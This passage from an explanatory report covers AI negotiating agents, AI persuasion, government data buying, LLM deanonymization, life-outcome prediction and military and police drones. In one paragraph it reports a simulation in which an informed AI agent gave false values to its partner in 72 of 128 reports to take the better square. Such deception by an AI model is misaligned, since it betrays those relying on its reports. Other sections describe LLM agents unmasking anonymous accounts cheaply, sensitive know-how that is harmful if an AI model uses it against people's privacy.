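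Smaller advantages had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the parallel one. In the parallel set, firm knowledge of the purchaser's urgency and lack of alternatives hurt the supplier, because almost no negotiations ended in a deal. The paper describes suppliers in this position as opening very high and conceding little, while purchasers bluffed about having other options. Both sides then got nothing, although any price between $70 and $150 would have suited them. But the researchers ran each version only three times, and their records do not establish which group of runs belongs to which version. The results are therefore better evidence that negotiations can collapse this way than of how often they do.

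Information about the other side can even hurt the negotiator who has it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI buyers and sellers negotiated contracts with ten terms, and the researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked summary of what the other wanted. Sellers did worse whenever at least one side had a summary than when neither did. When only the seller had one, the buyer did much better than with no summaries. The sellers seem to have used the summary partly to give buyers what they wanted, rather than to find the least they would accept, perhaps because developers train the models to be helpful.

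That tendency does not guarantee honesty. In another simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two agents explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only one agent could see the values, and it reported them to its partner. It was told to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, it reported that a square worth two points was worth nothing and that a square worth one point was worth two. The partner chose the overrated square, and the informed agent took the better one. Together they scored three points, the most possible from the squares on offer, so the false reports changed only how the points were split.

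### Stronger and weaker agents

If both sides send an AI agent to bargain for them, the agent's quality can matter as much as what it knows. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a small market for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the haggling. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

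People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. Among 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are noticeable differences when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling and $38 when a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer. The negotiating style people asked for made little difference. Those who wanted aggressive selling got higher prices, but only because their agents opened with higher asking prices.

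Since every agent worked from the same kind of interview, the gap came from the models. Anthropic found the same when it reran the book markets of *Project Swap* dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The main weakness of those markets was that the agents, though they traded well, often did not know enough about what their own people wanted.

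People with weaker agents in the December market got worse deals, but according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, the company concluded that "they didn't seem to notice it". This is not so surprising, because goods and money changed hands in only one of the four versions, in which everyone had an Opus agent, so nobody lost real money through having a Haiku agent. Still, a worse deal would not be much easier to notice in a real market. The bike's owner would have had to know about the $65 sale to see anything wrong with $38.

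*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer purchases with seven unequal pairings of models and also found that the side with the weaker agent lost money. The losses were small per deal but could add up for people who use a weaker agent for every purchase.

A more capable model does not always get its user a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had OpenAI models bargain over supplies, running 240 negotiations for each model at each retail price. When there was more money to divide, GPT-5.2 left more of it to the seller than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did. A company that cared only about its own purchasing costs would have done better with the weaker model. Some models barely respond to a bargaining advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) staged house sales, including one in which the buyer has young children, a cramped flat and no other house to consider. GPT-4o-mini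 kept returning to a price of $225,000 whichever side had the advantage, while GPT-4.1-nano often took the whole gain when it was selling.

Users can also improve their agents' results by taking part. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), payouts over seven bargaining games rose by an average of 13.7 per cent when a user joined in. A consultation beforehand produced about half of that gain, and a user who was present but contributed nothing of substance produced none. Users may have helped mainly by getting their agents to push harder, rather than by telling the agents their preferences. Knowing a user's preferences should help most in games where each side privately values several things differently, but those were the two games without a significant gain.

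### Could a system talk anyone into anything?

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) expects people to wear glasses through which an AI system sees and hears what they do. He describes a short film in which a couple and their son sit in a restaurant and each see a different virtual waiter, which reads that person's face and sells them more than they meant to order. Rosenberg does not consider overselling dinner a threat to society, but he argues that the same methods could spread propaganda tailored to each listener. The chapter reports no experiments.

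The evidence so far suggests that such a system can persuade many people, but not that it could persuade anyone of anything. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of participants who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect for one short conversation, but just over half of the opponents still did not support the policy. The debaters had also picked the policies they thought easiest to argue. People would presumably be harder to persuade on questions involving their religion or their children.

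The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies. Knowing more about the issue beforehand gave people some protection, but not much, as the AI's lead was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they were given another £1 about four and a half months later.

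Persuasion is also harder in ordinary life than in a paid study. The participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to take part, whereas most people can close the chat. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have a conversation like these, average opinion among all voters would shift by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. But they also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so disclosure alone may not protect people who do listen.

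A shopping assistant avoids several of these obstacles. The customer opens it herself, already wants to buy something, and may come back every week. The shop loses little if the effect fades within a month, because she only has to stay persuaded until she pays.

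## What changes when years of records about everyone can be searched together?

An agency can search old records about a person without speaking to her, and she may never find out, whereas a shopping assistant has to persuade a customer before its operator gains anything from her. Such searches now take far less human labor because language models can read and connect records that analysts used to spend a great deal of time on. Researchers have had much less success using the same kinds of records to predict what people will do next.

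### From a weather app to a name

Suppose that in 2021 a woman called Maria installs a weather app and lets it use her location to show the local forecast. Another company has paid the app's developer to include its code, which sends that company the phone's position throughout the day. The company can now sell the record of her movements to anyone.

A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, then sold the data the code collected to US military customers. This account comes from *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), that supports Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

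The records usually identify a phone by a code, not a name, but finding the owner's name is often easy. A phone that spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at one warehouse can belong to very few people. In KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026), Bill Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says police can already buy tools that work out where a device is overnight and where it goes during working hours.

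A few ordinary details can identify most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender together identify 87 per cent of Americans. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In a district of 10,000 people aged under 80, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender. If each combination were equally likely, about 84 per cent of people would be the only person in the district with theirs.

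Once a buyer knows whose phone it is, they can add every other record with the same name, address or number plate. They can also infer things that nobody recorded. If Maria's phone spends an hour at a cancer clinic every Tuesday, the buyer might guess that she is having treatment, but she may be driving her father there. A wrong link does more damage than a wrong guess, because a buyer who confuses Maria with her flatmate will attribute the flatmate's whole history to Maria.

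In 2026 an official wants a list of everyone who went to a demonstration in 2021. Nobody was thinking of such a list when the app recorded Maria's position, and she may have gone only because her sister asked her to. Deleting the app now would stop new records but leave the old ones and any copies the broker has sold. Customers in Acquisti and Varian's model can refuse an offer in time, but Maria would have had to refuse the tracking five years before anyone thought of the list.

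She can't rely on current policy either. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped buying phone location data in 2023, after an official investigation, but signed a new contract for it in 2025, according to a letter from 72 members of Congress quoted in Common Dreams' *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Probe Into DHS Warrantless Location Tracking*. A broker that kept its files from those two years could sell the agency the location data it hadn't bought at the time.

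### What US agencies buy

The best-documented purchases are the ones agencies have acknowledged in memos and letters. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, admitted in January 2021 that it had been buying the locations of phones in the United States for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else any of them has been. The table gives the main purchases that the ACLU and CDT list.

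| Data | What it can reveal | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | Where a phone has been, and which phones were at a given place | Defense Intelligence Agency, Special Operations Command, ICE, Customs and Border Protection |
| Internet traffic records | Which websites a person has visited | National Security Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency, Cyber Command and two other military agencies |
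| Utility, driving-licence and number-plate records | Where a person lives and which car is theirs | ICE, partly from state and local databases |

It is less clear whether the FBI buys location data. Its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information and has gained valuable intelligence from it, and he declined to rule out buying location data. Jacobs (2026) treats this as confirmation that it does in *FBI admits buying Americans' location data and says it won't stop*. But a spokesperson would not tell reporters which data the bureau buys, and Patel's predecessor had indicated in 2023 that it no longer bought location data gathered through advertising.

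Defenders of the practice point out that anyone can buy this data. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, argued at the hearing that the key words were "commercially available" and that it would be odd for an advertiser to see something that an agency hunting terrorists could not. But an advertiser can't arrest Maria or refuse her a visa. Courts have not yet decided whether agencies need a warrant to buy the data.

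Penlink, which supplies ICE with a phone-tracking program called Webloc, told reporters that its vendors filter sensitive places such as hospitals, schools and religious institutions out of the data. That would hide Maria's visits to the clinic, but not her home address or her presence at the demonstration.

Nobody outside government knows the total size of these purchases. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its first report on their commercial data, with statistics on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report widened the transparency gap between the intelligence agencies and federal police forces, and he wants Congress to make the police disclose what they buy too.

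### The labour of reading

Governments could collect and search records in bulk long before language models existed. The National Security Agency was gathering the phone records of millions of Americans in 2013, and Locate X runs on just a map and a database. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, therefore overstates the case when she says in Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that mass surveillance would be impossible today without AI.

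An agency that held everyone's records still needed people to read them. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of 300 million residents, the work would take 50 million hours, or a year for 25,000 full-time analysts. Most people were safe from scrutiny because nobody had time to read their records. A cheap language model can read ten years of one person's purchases for about ten cents, so it could read a file of that length on every resident for roughly $30 million.

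Joining records takes labour too. One database may have "M. Santos, 14 Mill Lane" and another "Maria Santos-Reyes, Flat 2, 14 Mill Ln", and somebody has to decide whether they are the same person, a task engineers call entity resolution. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies in October 2026 for a system that would save analysts' time by doing this automatically. It would compare spelling, meaning and connections to other records. The planned system is for records about companies and other organisations, but similar methods work on people.

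Language models also make it possible to use unlabelled text. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and co-authors, tested whether models could infer personal facts from what people had written on Reddit, a discussion site. Human readers had annotated 520 profiles with eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6 per cent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers would have and took about a 240th of the time. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that human readers can make the same inferences, so the models mainly speed up an existing risk. The speed matters a great deal to Maria, because no human reader would have spent an afternoon on her old comments.

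### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues went further and had an AI agent with web access try to identify the people behind 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers first removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It correctly identified 67 per cent of the users (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

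A second test worked in the other direction, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system found 45 per cent of the matching accounts when it was set to hold back uncertain answers so that 99 per cent of those it gave were right. An older method, which researchers first used to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

Abandoning an account and starting another gives only partial protection. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an older and a newer set, at least a year apart, and mixed the newer sets with those of 5,000 other people. With 99 per cent of its matches correct, their system paired about a third of the users' older and newer sets. People who wrote more were much easier to find. In a separate test based on film discussions, with 90 per cent of matches correct, the system identified 3 per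 cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

These tests probably make identification look easier than it usually is. People who link a forum account to a LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide, and two halves of one person's account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. The test closest to a real case used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of scientists talking to an AI interviewer about their work. Out of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though Lermen and colleagues could not fully verify the matches.

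### Searching for 3,000 people among 300 million

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a government wants to find 3,000 people planning a serious crime in a population of 300 million. Its software detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 3,000 | 2,970 |
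| Everyone else | 299,997,000 | 299,997 |
| Total | 300,000,000 | 302,967 |

About 303,000 people are on the list, and only 1 per cent of them are targets. For half the list to be real targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A list like this used to be nearly useless. If an investigator took five hours per name, one list would occupy about 750 people for a year, so an agency would narrow it with other evidence or drop it. At $1 to $4 a person, the cost in the Hacker News test, an AI agent could investigate everyone on the list for $300,000 to $1.2 million, and the agency could repeat the search the next month.

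An automated second review might help people on the list by clearing them. Suppose it keeps 99 per cent of the real targets and clears 99 per cent of the others. The list shrinks to about 2,940 targets and 3,000 innocent people. But this works only if the review makes different mistakes from the first search. If it repeats all of them, it clears nobody. Both are likely to use the same records, so an aid worker who travels to war zones, sends money abroad and changes phones often may look suspicious both times.

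A false alarm costs the agency a few dollars, but the harm to the innocent person can be much greater. Customs and Border Protection already analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for its agents to stop and search, as ACLU and CDT describe. A driver who takes an unusual route to visit her mother may not know why agents stopped her, so she has no chance to explain. Records of her journeys also stay in the database, and the same pattern can flag her again. If each mistake costs the agency so little, it has little reason to spend more on avoiding them.

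Officials can also start with a person and look for a suspicious pattern that fits. Suppose they have 1,000 unrelated patterns, each wrongly matching 0.1 per cent of innocent people. The chance that an innocent person matches none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so 63 per cent of innocent people will match at least one. An agency with more years of records can try more patterns.

Rare targets cause the same difficulty in identifying anonymous accounts. If most of the accounts in a search belong to people who are not in the pool of candidates, a system has many chances to name somebody wrongly. Lermen and colleagues calculate precision as

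πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts that have a true match, *T* is the share of those that the system matches correctly, *M* is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and *F* is the share of accounts without a true match for which it names somebody anyway. They report that their system would still find at least 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had one.

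The test is too small to support this claim. With π at 0.0001 and *T* at 0.09, precision reaches 90 per cent only if *F* is no higher than about one in a million. The test included about 5,000 accounts without a match, so the system must have named nobody wrongly among them at that setting. But a system that errs once in every 5,000 accounts would also make no mistakes in more than a third of such tests, and at that error rate only about 4 per cent of its matches would be right. An agency that used it to search millions of accounts could wrongly accuse a great many people.

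### Knowing the past and predicting the future

An official can look up whether someone's phone was at a demonstration, but can only predict whether that person will break the law next year. Researchers have found individual lives hard to predict, even with very detailed records.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. A US study had followed more than 4,200 families from a child's birth, and hundreds of researchers used the data up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family was short of money. They submitted 160 models, all of which performed poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The usual score is R², which is zero for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and one for a model that is always right. The best R² for school grades was 0.19, according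 to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). The typical error was therefore only about 10 per cent smaller than from guessing the average.

Because those six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes from more than 15,000 variables, training thousands of models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than the average would. Height and household income were much more predictable, with R² values of 0.62 and 0.53. But the elaborate models were rarely much better than a model with a single variable, and the median improvement was 0.01. For height, a child's sex and height at nine gave almost the same accuracy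 as the best elaborate model.

Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families in this analysis, and they caution that larger datasets or newer methods could do better. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of both. Teams used official records on the whole Dutch population to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, training their models on about four million people. The best model found 64 per cent of those who had a child, but only 55 per cent of the people it picked out had one. About 15 per cent of this population had a child in those years, so the task was far easier than finding 3,000 people among 300 million.

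More advanced AI did not help. One team adapted life2vec, a model that *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced to predict early deaths from Danish records, and another adapted a large language model. Both did slightly worse than an older technique based on decision trees. More data would probably not have helped much either, since the best model improved little with data on more than 100,000 people.

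A model trained on a survey of just 987 people did better than the one trained on official records. It identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it predicted would have a child did. This was partly because births were more common in the survey group, but the survey model still did slightly better after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for that. It also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

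The survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only the answer to this question came fairly close to the best survey model, and two of the better models became substantially less accurate without it. Tax and housing records don't contain this answer, and Hayek thought a central planner would miss this kind of knowledge.

Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since couples who want a child may or may not conceive in a given month. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and found that a model could still, in principle, do far better than any of the teams did, so lives may not always be this hard to predict. Short-term habits are already easier to predict. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life* reports a score of 0.78 for the best of four methods of predicting people's daily movements from their phones, because most people go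 back to the same few places.

People tell search engines and chatbots about plans they have not mentioned to their families, so a company that keeps those searches and conversations may hold many of the answers to the Dutch survey that are missing from the official records. None of these studies tested such data.

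## What do large drone fleets add?

A company that holds a shopper's records usually learns more about her only when she buys, searches or says something. A drone operator can send a camera to look for the information it lacks, use the same drone to follow or attack what the camera finds, and keep the footage to improve the software for the next flight. Drones are therefore the standard example of how knowledge and power could build on each other. Ukraine's army does all three in its war with Russia, while police in American cities use drones mostly for observation.

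### From footage to a menu item

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a tank at the edge of a wood. The video goes to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system, and some of it later reaches the people who prepare training data. They pick out frames, draw a box around the tank in each one and label it. A model predicts where the boxes should go and what they contain, and training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. After thousands or tens of thousands of examples, the model can mark tanks in footage that nobody has labelled. Engineers test it on frames that were not used in training and count the false alarms and missed targets.

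They can then load the model onto a drone's own computer. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, explains that a category in the training data becomes an item on the weapon's menu. When a soldier selects "tanks", the drone can search for them by itself.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, lists two common ways to use such software. In one, a pilot picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target on its own and follows its instructions. Most AI drones in use still need a person to confirm the target. But Головне в Україні reports that both armies have used a few that work without this confirmation, and that a Russian one killed three people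 in a southern Ukrainian town in July.

If a second drone films the strike, the crew can see whether the tank burned or turned out to be a decoy, and engineers gain another example. These records probably have a gap, however, because jamming can cut a drone's video link. An archive of received video may therefore contain the fewest examples of the conditions in which drones do worst.

### Two million hours, or five million frames

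Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced in March 2026 that allies could train AI on the country's battlefield data. The archive holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters (2026) in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a report for the German broadcaster DW.

Those numbers may come from a different archive. In December 2024 the founder of OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters the system had collected two million hours and was adding five or six terabytes a day. ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, which carries the Reuters story, describes the defence ministry's Avengers as a separate system. If Ritters's figures come from OCHI, they are also nearly two years old, and Ukraine probably has much more footage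 by now.

The ministry reports five million labelled frames for its own platform, Avengers Labs. At 25 frames a second, that many consecutive frames would make 56 hours of video. Two million hours of video contain 180 billion frames, so five million is about 0.003 per cent of them. If labelling a frame takes 30 seconds, one person working full time would need about 20 years to label five million frames and 750,000 years to label 180 billion. A developer who makes AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

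### How well do the drones do?

According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, software trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no method for counting the targets the software missed. The kind of target missed also matters, since a tank in an open field is much easier to find than a man under trees.

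According to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, the head of a company that trained a combat model on the platform claims that false signals stayed below 5 per cent in training. This could mean that at most one alarm in 20 is false, in which case a soldier can usually trust the software. But it could also mean that the software raises a false alarm on up to 5 per cent of frames that contain no target. At that upper limit, a drone that checks one frame a second over 20 minutes of empty countryside would raise 60 false alarms.

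Neither figure measures how many missions succeed. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, write that a large percentage of drone missions fail, mostly because of the radio link between drone and pilot, and that success rates are rising quickly as drones gain software that recognises targets, but they give no percentages. Suppose that out of 100 drones, 30 hit their target, 50 fail because of jamming and 20 fail for reasons such software can't fix, such as broken motors. If onboard guidance let 40 of the jammed drones hit their targets, hits would rise from 30 to 70.

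### Why other countries want the footage

Ukraine has the data but little computing power, while many of its allies have the computing power but little data. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the US Navy captures too little of it to train models, according to an official quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy. The United States and Israel have combat footage, but much of it shows weaker opponents from high above. An army that expects to fight a well-equipped enemy needs examples of how that enemy's vehicles and soldiers hide from drones.

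Ukraine charges nothing for access, but companies must license any software they develop with the data to its army. Their engineers work inside a closed computing environment and cannot download the footage. The companies therefore depend on Ukraine for new material, and Ukraine can end their access if relations worsen. In September, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain had become the first foreign government to get access to the platform. Up to a dozen British companies can take part. The ministry removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

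Some Ukrainian footage is available elsewhere. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, offers half a million hours of it for training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

The archive also loses value as the war changes. A model trained on last year's tanks may miss one fitted with a metal cage to protect it from drones, and a future war in a desert or at sea would look different. Russia collects battlefield data too, but analysts told Euromaidan Press that it has fallen behind Ukraine in putting the data into searchable systems that ordinary soldiers can use. Even well-organised footage is useless until engineers know what problem they want to solve. For example, a model needs different training to spot a long-range attack drone in the distance than to track a small one 200 metres away.

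### An exabyte of video

Video fills storage much faster than text does. At 25 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for sharp video, an hour takes up 11.25 gigabytes. Ten thousand drones filming around the clock would produce 2.7 petabytes a day and an exabyte in 370 days. Ukraine's archive, at five terabytes a day, would take about 550 years to add that much.

Keeping 10,000 drones in the air would take a fleet of 30,000 if each one flies for half an hour and then recharges for an hour. Ukraine's saved footage is probably less sharp. Two million hours over roughly 1,000 days is 2,000 hours a day, so at 5.5 terabytes a day, each hour takes up only 2.75 gigabytes. Euromaidan Press reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air. If they all filmed all day at that lower quality, they would produce about 600 terabytes daily, over 100 times what OCHI was saving in 2024. Either far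 fewer drones fly at any one moment, or most of the video never reaches OCHI's archive.

A language model could look through an exabyte of video once for about $9 million. An exabyte holds about 89 million hours of video at 25 megabits a second. Google's Gemini models have by default taken one frame a second and turned each into about 260 tokens, or about 940,000 tokens an hour. The estimate rounds this to a million tokens an hour and assumes a price of $0.10 per million tokens. At the same price, an exabyte of text would cost $25 billion, because each token covers only four bytes of text but about 11,000 bytes of video.

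The $0.10 is OpenAI's price for short prompts to GPT-6 Luna, so an operator would have to send the footage in small pieces. Other models also count images differently. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be $90 million, which many governments could afford.

The low price comes from discarding most of the video. At one frame a second, the model receives one frame in 25, so an event lasting a fifth of a second has a one in five chance of appearing in a frame it receives. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 20 metres between frames, so in traffic the model may confuse it with another car. Shrinking the frames also loses detail. If software reduces an image from 3,840 pixels across to 768, a person 20 pixels tall becomes four pixels tall. An operator can examine every frame with a small model trained to find one kind of object, but that model will not detect anything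 else.

### Police drones that answer calls

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a police drone sits in a rooftop dock and flies to the scene of an emergency call. In Orlando, Florida, software scans calls for words that suggest gunfire or a burglary and alerts staff while the caller is still talking. The staff decide whether to launch a drone, which can send officers video before they arrive.

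US rules normally require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, so police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly one across a city from a desk. The FAA simplified the waiver process in April 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had obtained waivers through the simplified process, compared with 976 in the previous seven years (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*). Many of these agencies have not yet started a programme.

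Most of the performance figures in this table come from Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026), which reports what police leaders said at an event sponsored by Skydio, a drone maker. The Knoxville figures come from Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville* and are the police department's plans for its new programme.

| Place | Drones or docks | Reach | Drone arrives first |
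|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati, Ohio | 25 drones | About 90% of the city | No figure |
| Orlando, Florida | 11 drones | Anywhere in the city in about 2–5 minutes | 77% of the time |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | 26 drones | No figure | 83% of the time |
| Knoxville, Tennessee | 12 docks | Nearly anywhere within 90 seconds | No figure |

A drone that arrives early can help both the police and the public. Cincinnati's police say drone video let them call off an officer 21 per cent of the time, for instance because the cars in a crash had already left. In Orlando, a drone found an autistic child who had left a parent's car on a busy tourist street.

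Covering 90 per cent of a city means that a drone can reach that much of it, not that drones are watching all of it. Jefferson Parish reported about 17,000 flights since November 2025. If each lasted 20 minutes, an average of about one of its 26 drones was in the air at any time. Orlando owns 11 drones and has an area of 104 square miles. If one drone could usefully watch a quarter of a square mile, the city would need 416 in the air at once to see everything.

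The cameras still record people who have nothing to do with a call. Lipton points out that many flights are for minor matters such as loud music, and drones can film back gardens and through windows on the way. Police can store the video and search it later. A drone needs little extra software to read number plates, and Flock Safety, which supplies police drones, has already added plate reading to its drones.

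Knoxville's drones have no number-plate readers or facial recognition. Police department policy and state law bar using them for random patrols, and the department says it will delete footage after 15 days unless it is evidence. The docks and aircraft could also support regular patrols if the rules changed.

### What continuous watching produced in Baltimore

Baltimore tried something much closer to constant surveillance in 2020. For six months, a contractor flew aircraft over the city and photographed it once a second in daylight, with each image covering about 32 square miles. The plan was to record around 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decision that gives these details, held that police needed a warrant to use the data.

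The contract limited the images to one pixel per person, although the cameras could have shown more. An analyst who knew where a shooting had happened could find the dots nearby and follow one, second by second, to see where that person had come from and where they went next. When the dot passed a street camera or number-plate reader, a clearer picture might show who the person was. Analysts could also trace the people a suspect had met. A drone sent to an emergency call could not have done this, because it would have no record of the hours before the call.

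The programme produced 6.7 million images covering 1,917 hours, but they helped with few crimes. Police figures in the Daily Herald for the first three months show where the rest dropped out:

| Murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, May to July 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 778 |
| During flight hours | 181 |
| Also within the area on camera | 96 |
| Analysed from the air | 81 |
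| Analysed and provisionally closed with an arrest | 17 |

In Baltimore's aerial investigation pilot, police closed 21 per cent of the cases with aerial analysis and 16 per cent of the others. The comparison is weak, because many cases end with an arrest at the scene and never need aerial images. *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021), by the research organisation RAND, therefore looked only at crimes that police had not solved within a day. Police solved 7 percentage points more of these crimes when they had aerial evidence, which suggests about 11 extra solved crimes in six months. RAND stressed that the findings were preliminary.

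That is one extra solved crime for every 174 hours of recording. The city's initial funding request was $3.7 million, or about $335,000 for each of the 11 extra solved crimes. But the programme began with one aircraft, added a second almost two months later and never used the planned third. More aircraft with night cameras would have recorded more crimes, but also more of the movements of people who had nothing to do with them.

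Labour limited the programme too. Between 15 and 25 analysts worked on the images, and their first report on a crime could take 18 hours. Software that followed every dot automatically could map where each person went, even before anybody reported a crime. It would make mistakes when dots crossed or disappeared under a bridge, and could attribute a suspect's route to an innocent passer-by.

Baltimore's police had said the contractor would keep images for 45 days, but it kept all images from the first three months indefinitely, and most of the later ones. Whenever police asked about a crime, the contractor could save the whole day's images of the city, and police asked about crimes on most days. The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore’s Aerial Investigation Research (AIR)* found that police had also requested tracking not tied to a crime scene, although they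 had presented the programme as a way to follow people to and from crime scenes. After the flights ended, the police and the contractor deleted all but 14.2 per cent of the images.

### Soldiers who refuse

A government that wants to use force against its own people normally needs many others to carry out its orders, and some may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, which collapsed soon afterwards. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

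Drones could weaken this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning the public. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly do so. With ten drone operators, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. One refusal would rarely stop an operation, but a warning might, and people who see a colleague refuse are more likely to refuse too. A commander can also find ten loyal people much more easily than 1,000.

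Developers could build the software to reject some orders, but whoever controls it could probably remove the restriction. Drones could also watch soldiers and police, making it harder for them to organise a refusal.

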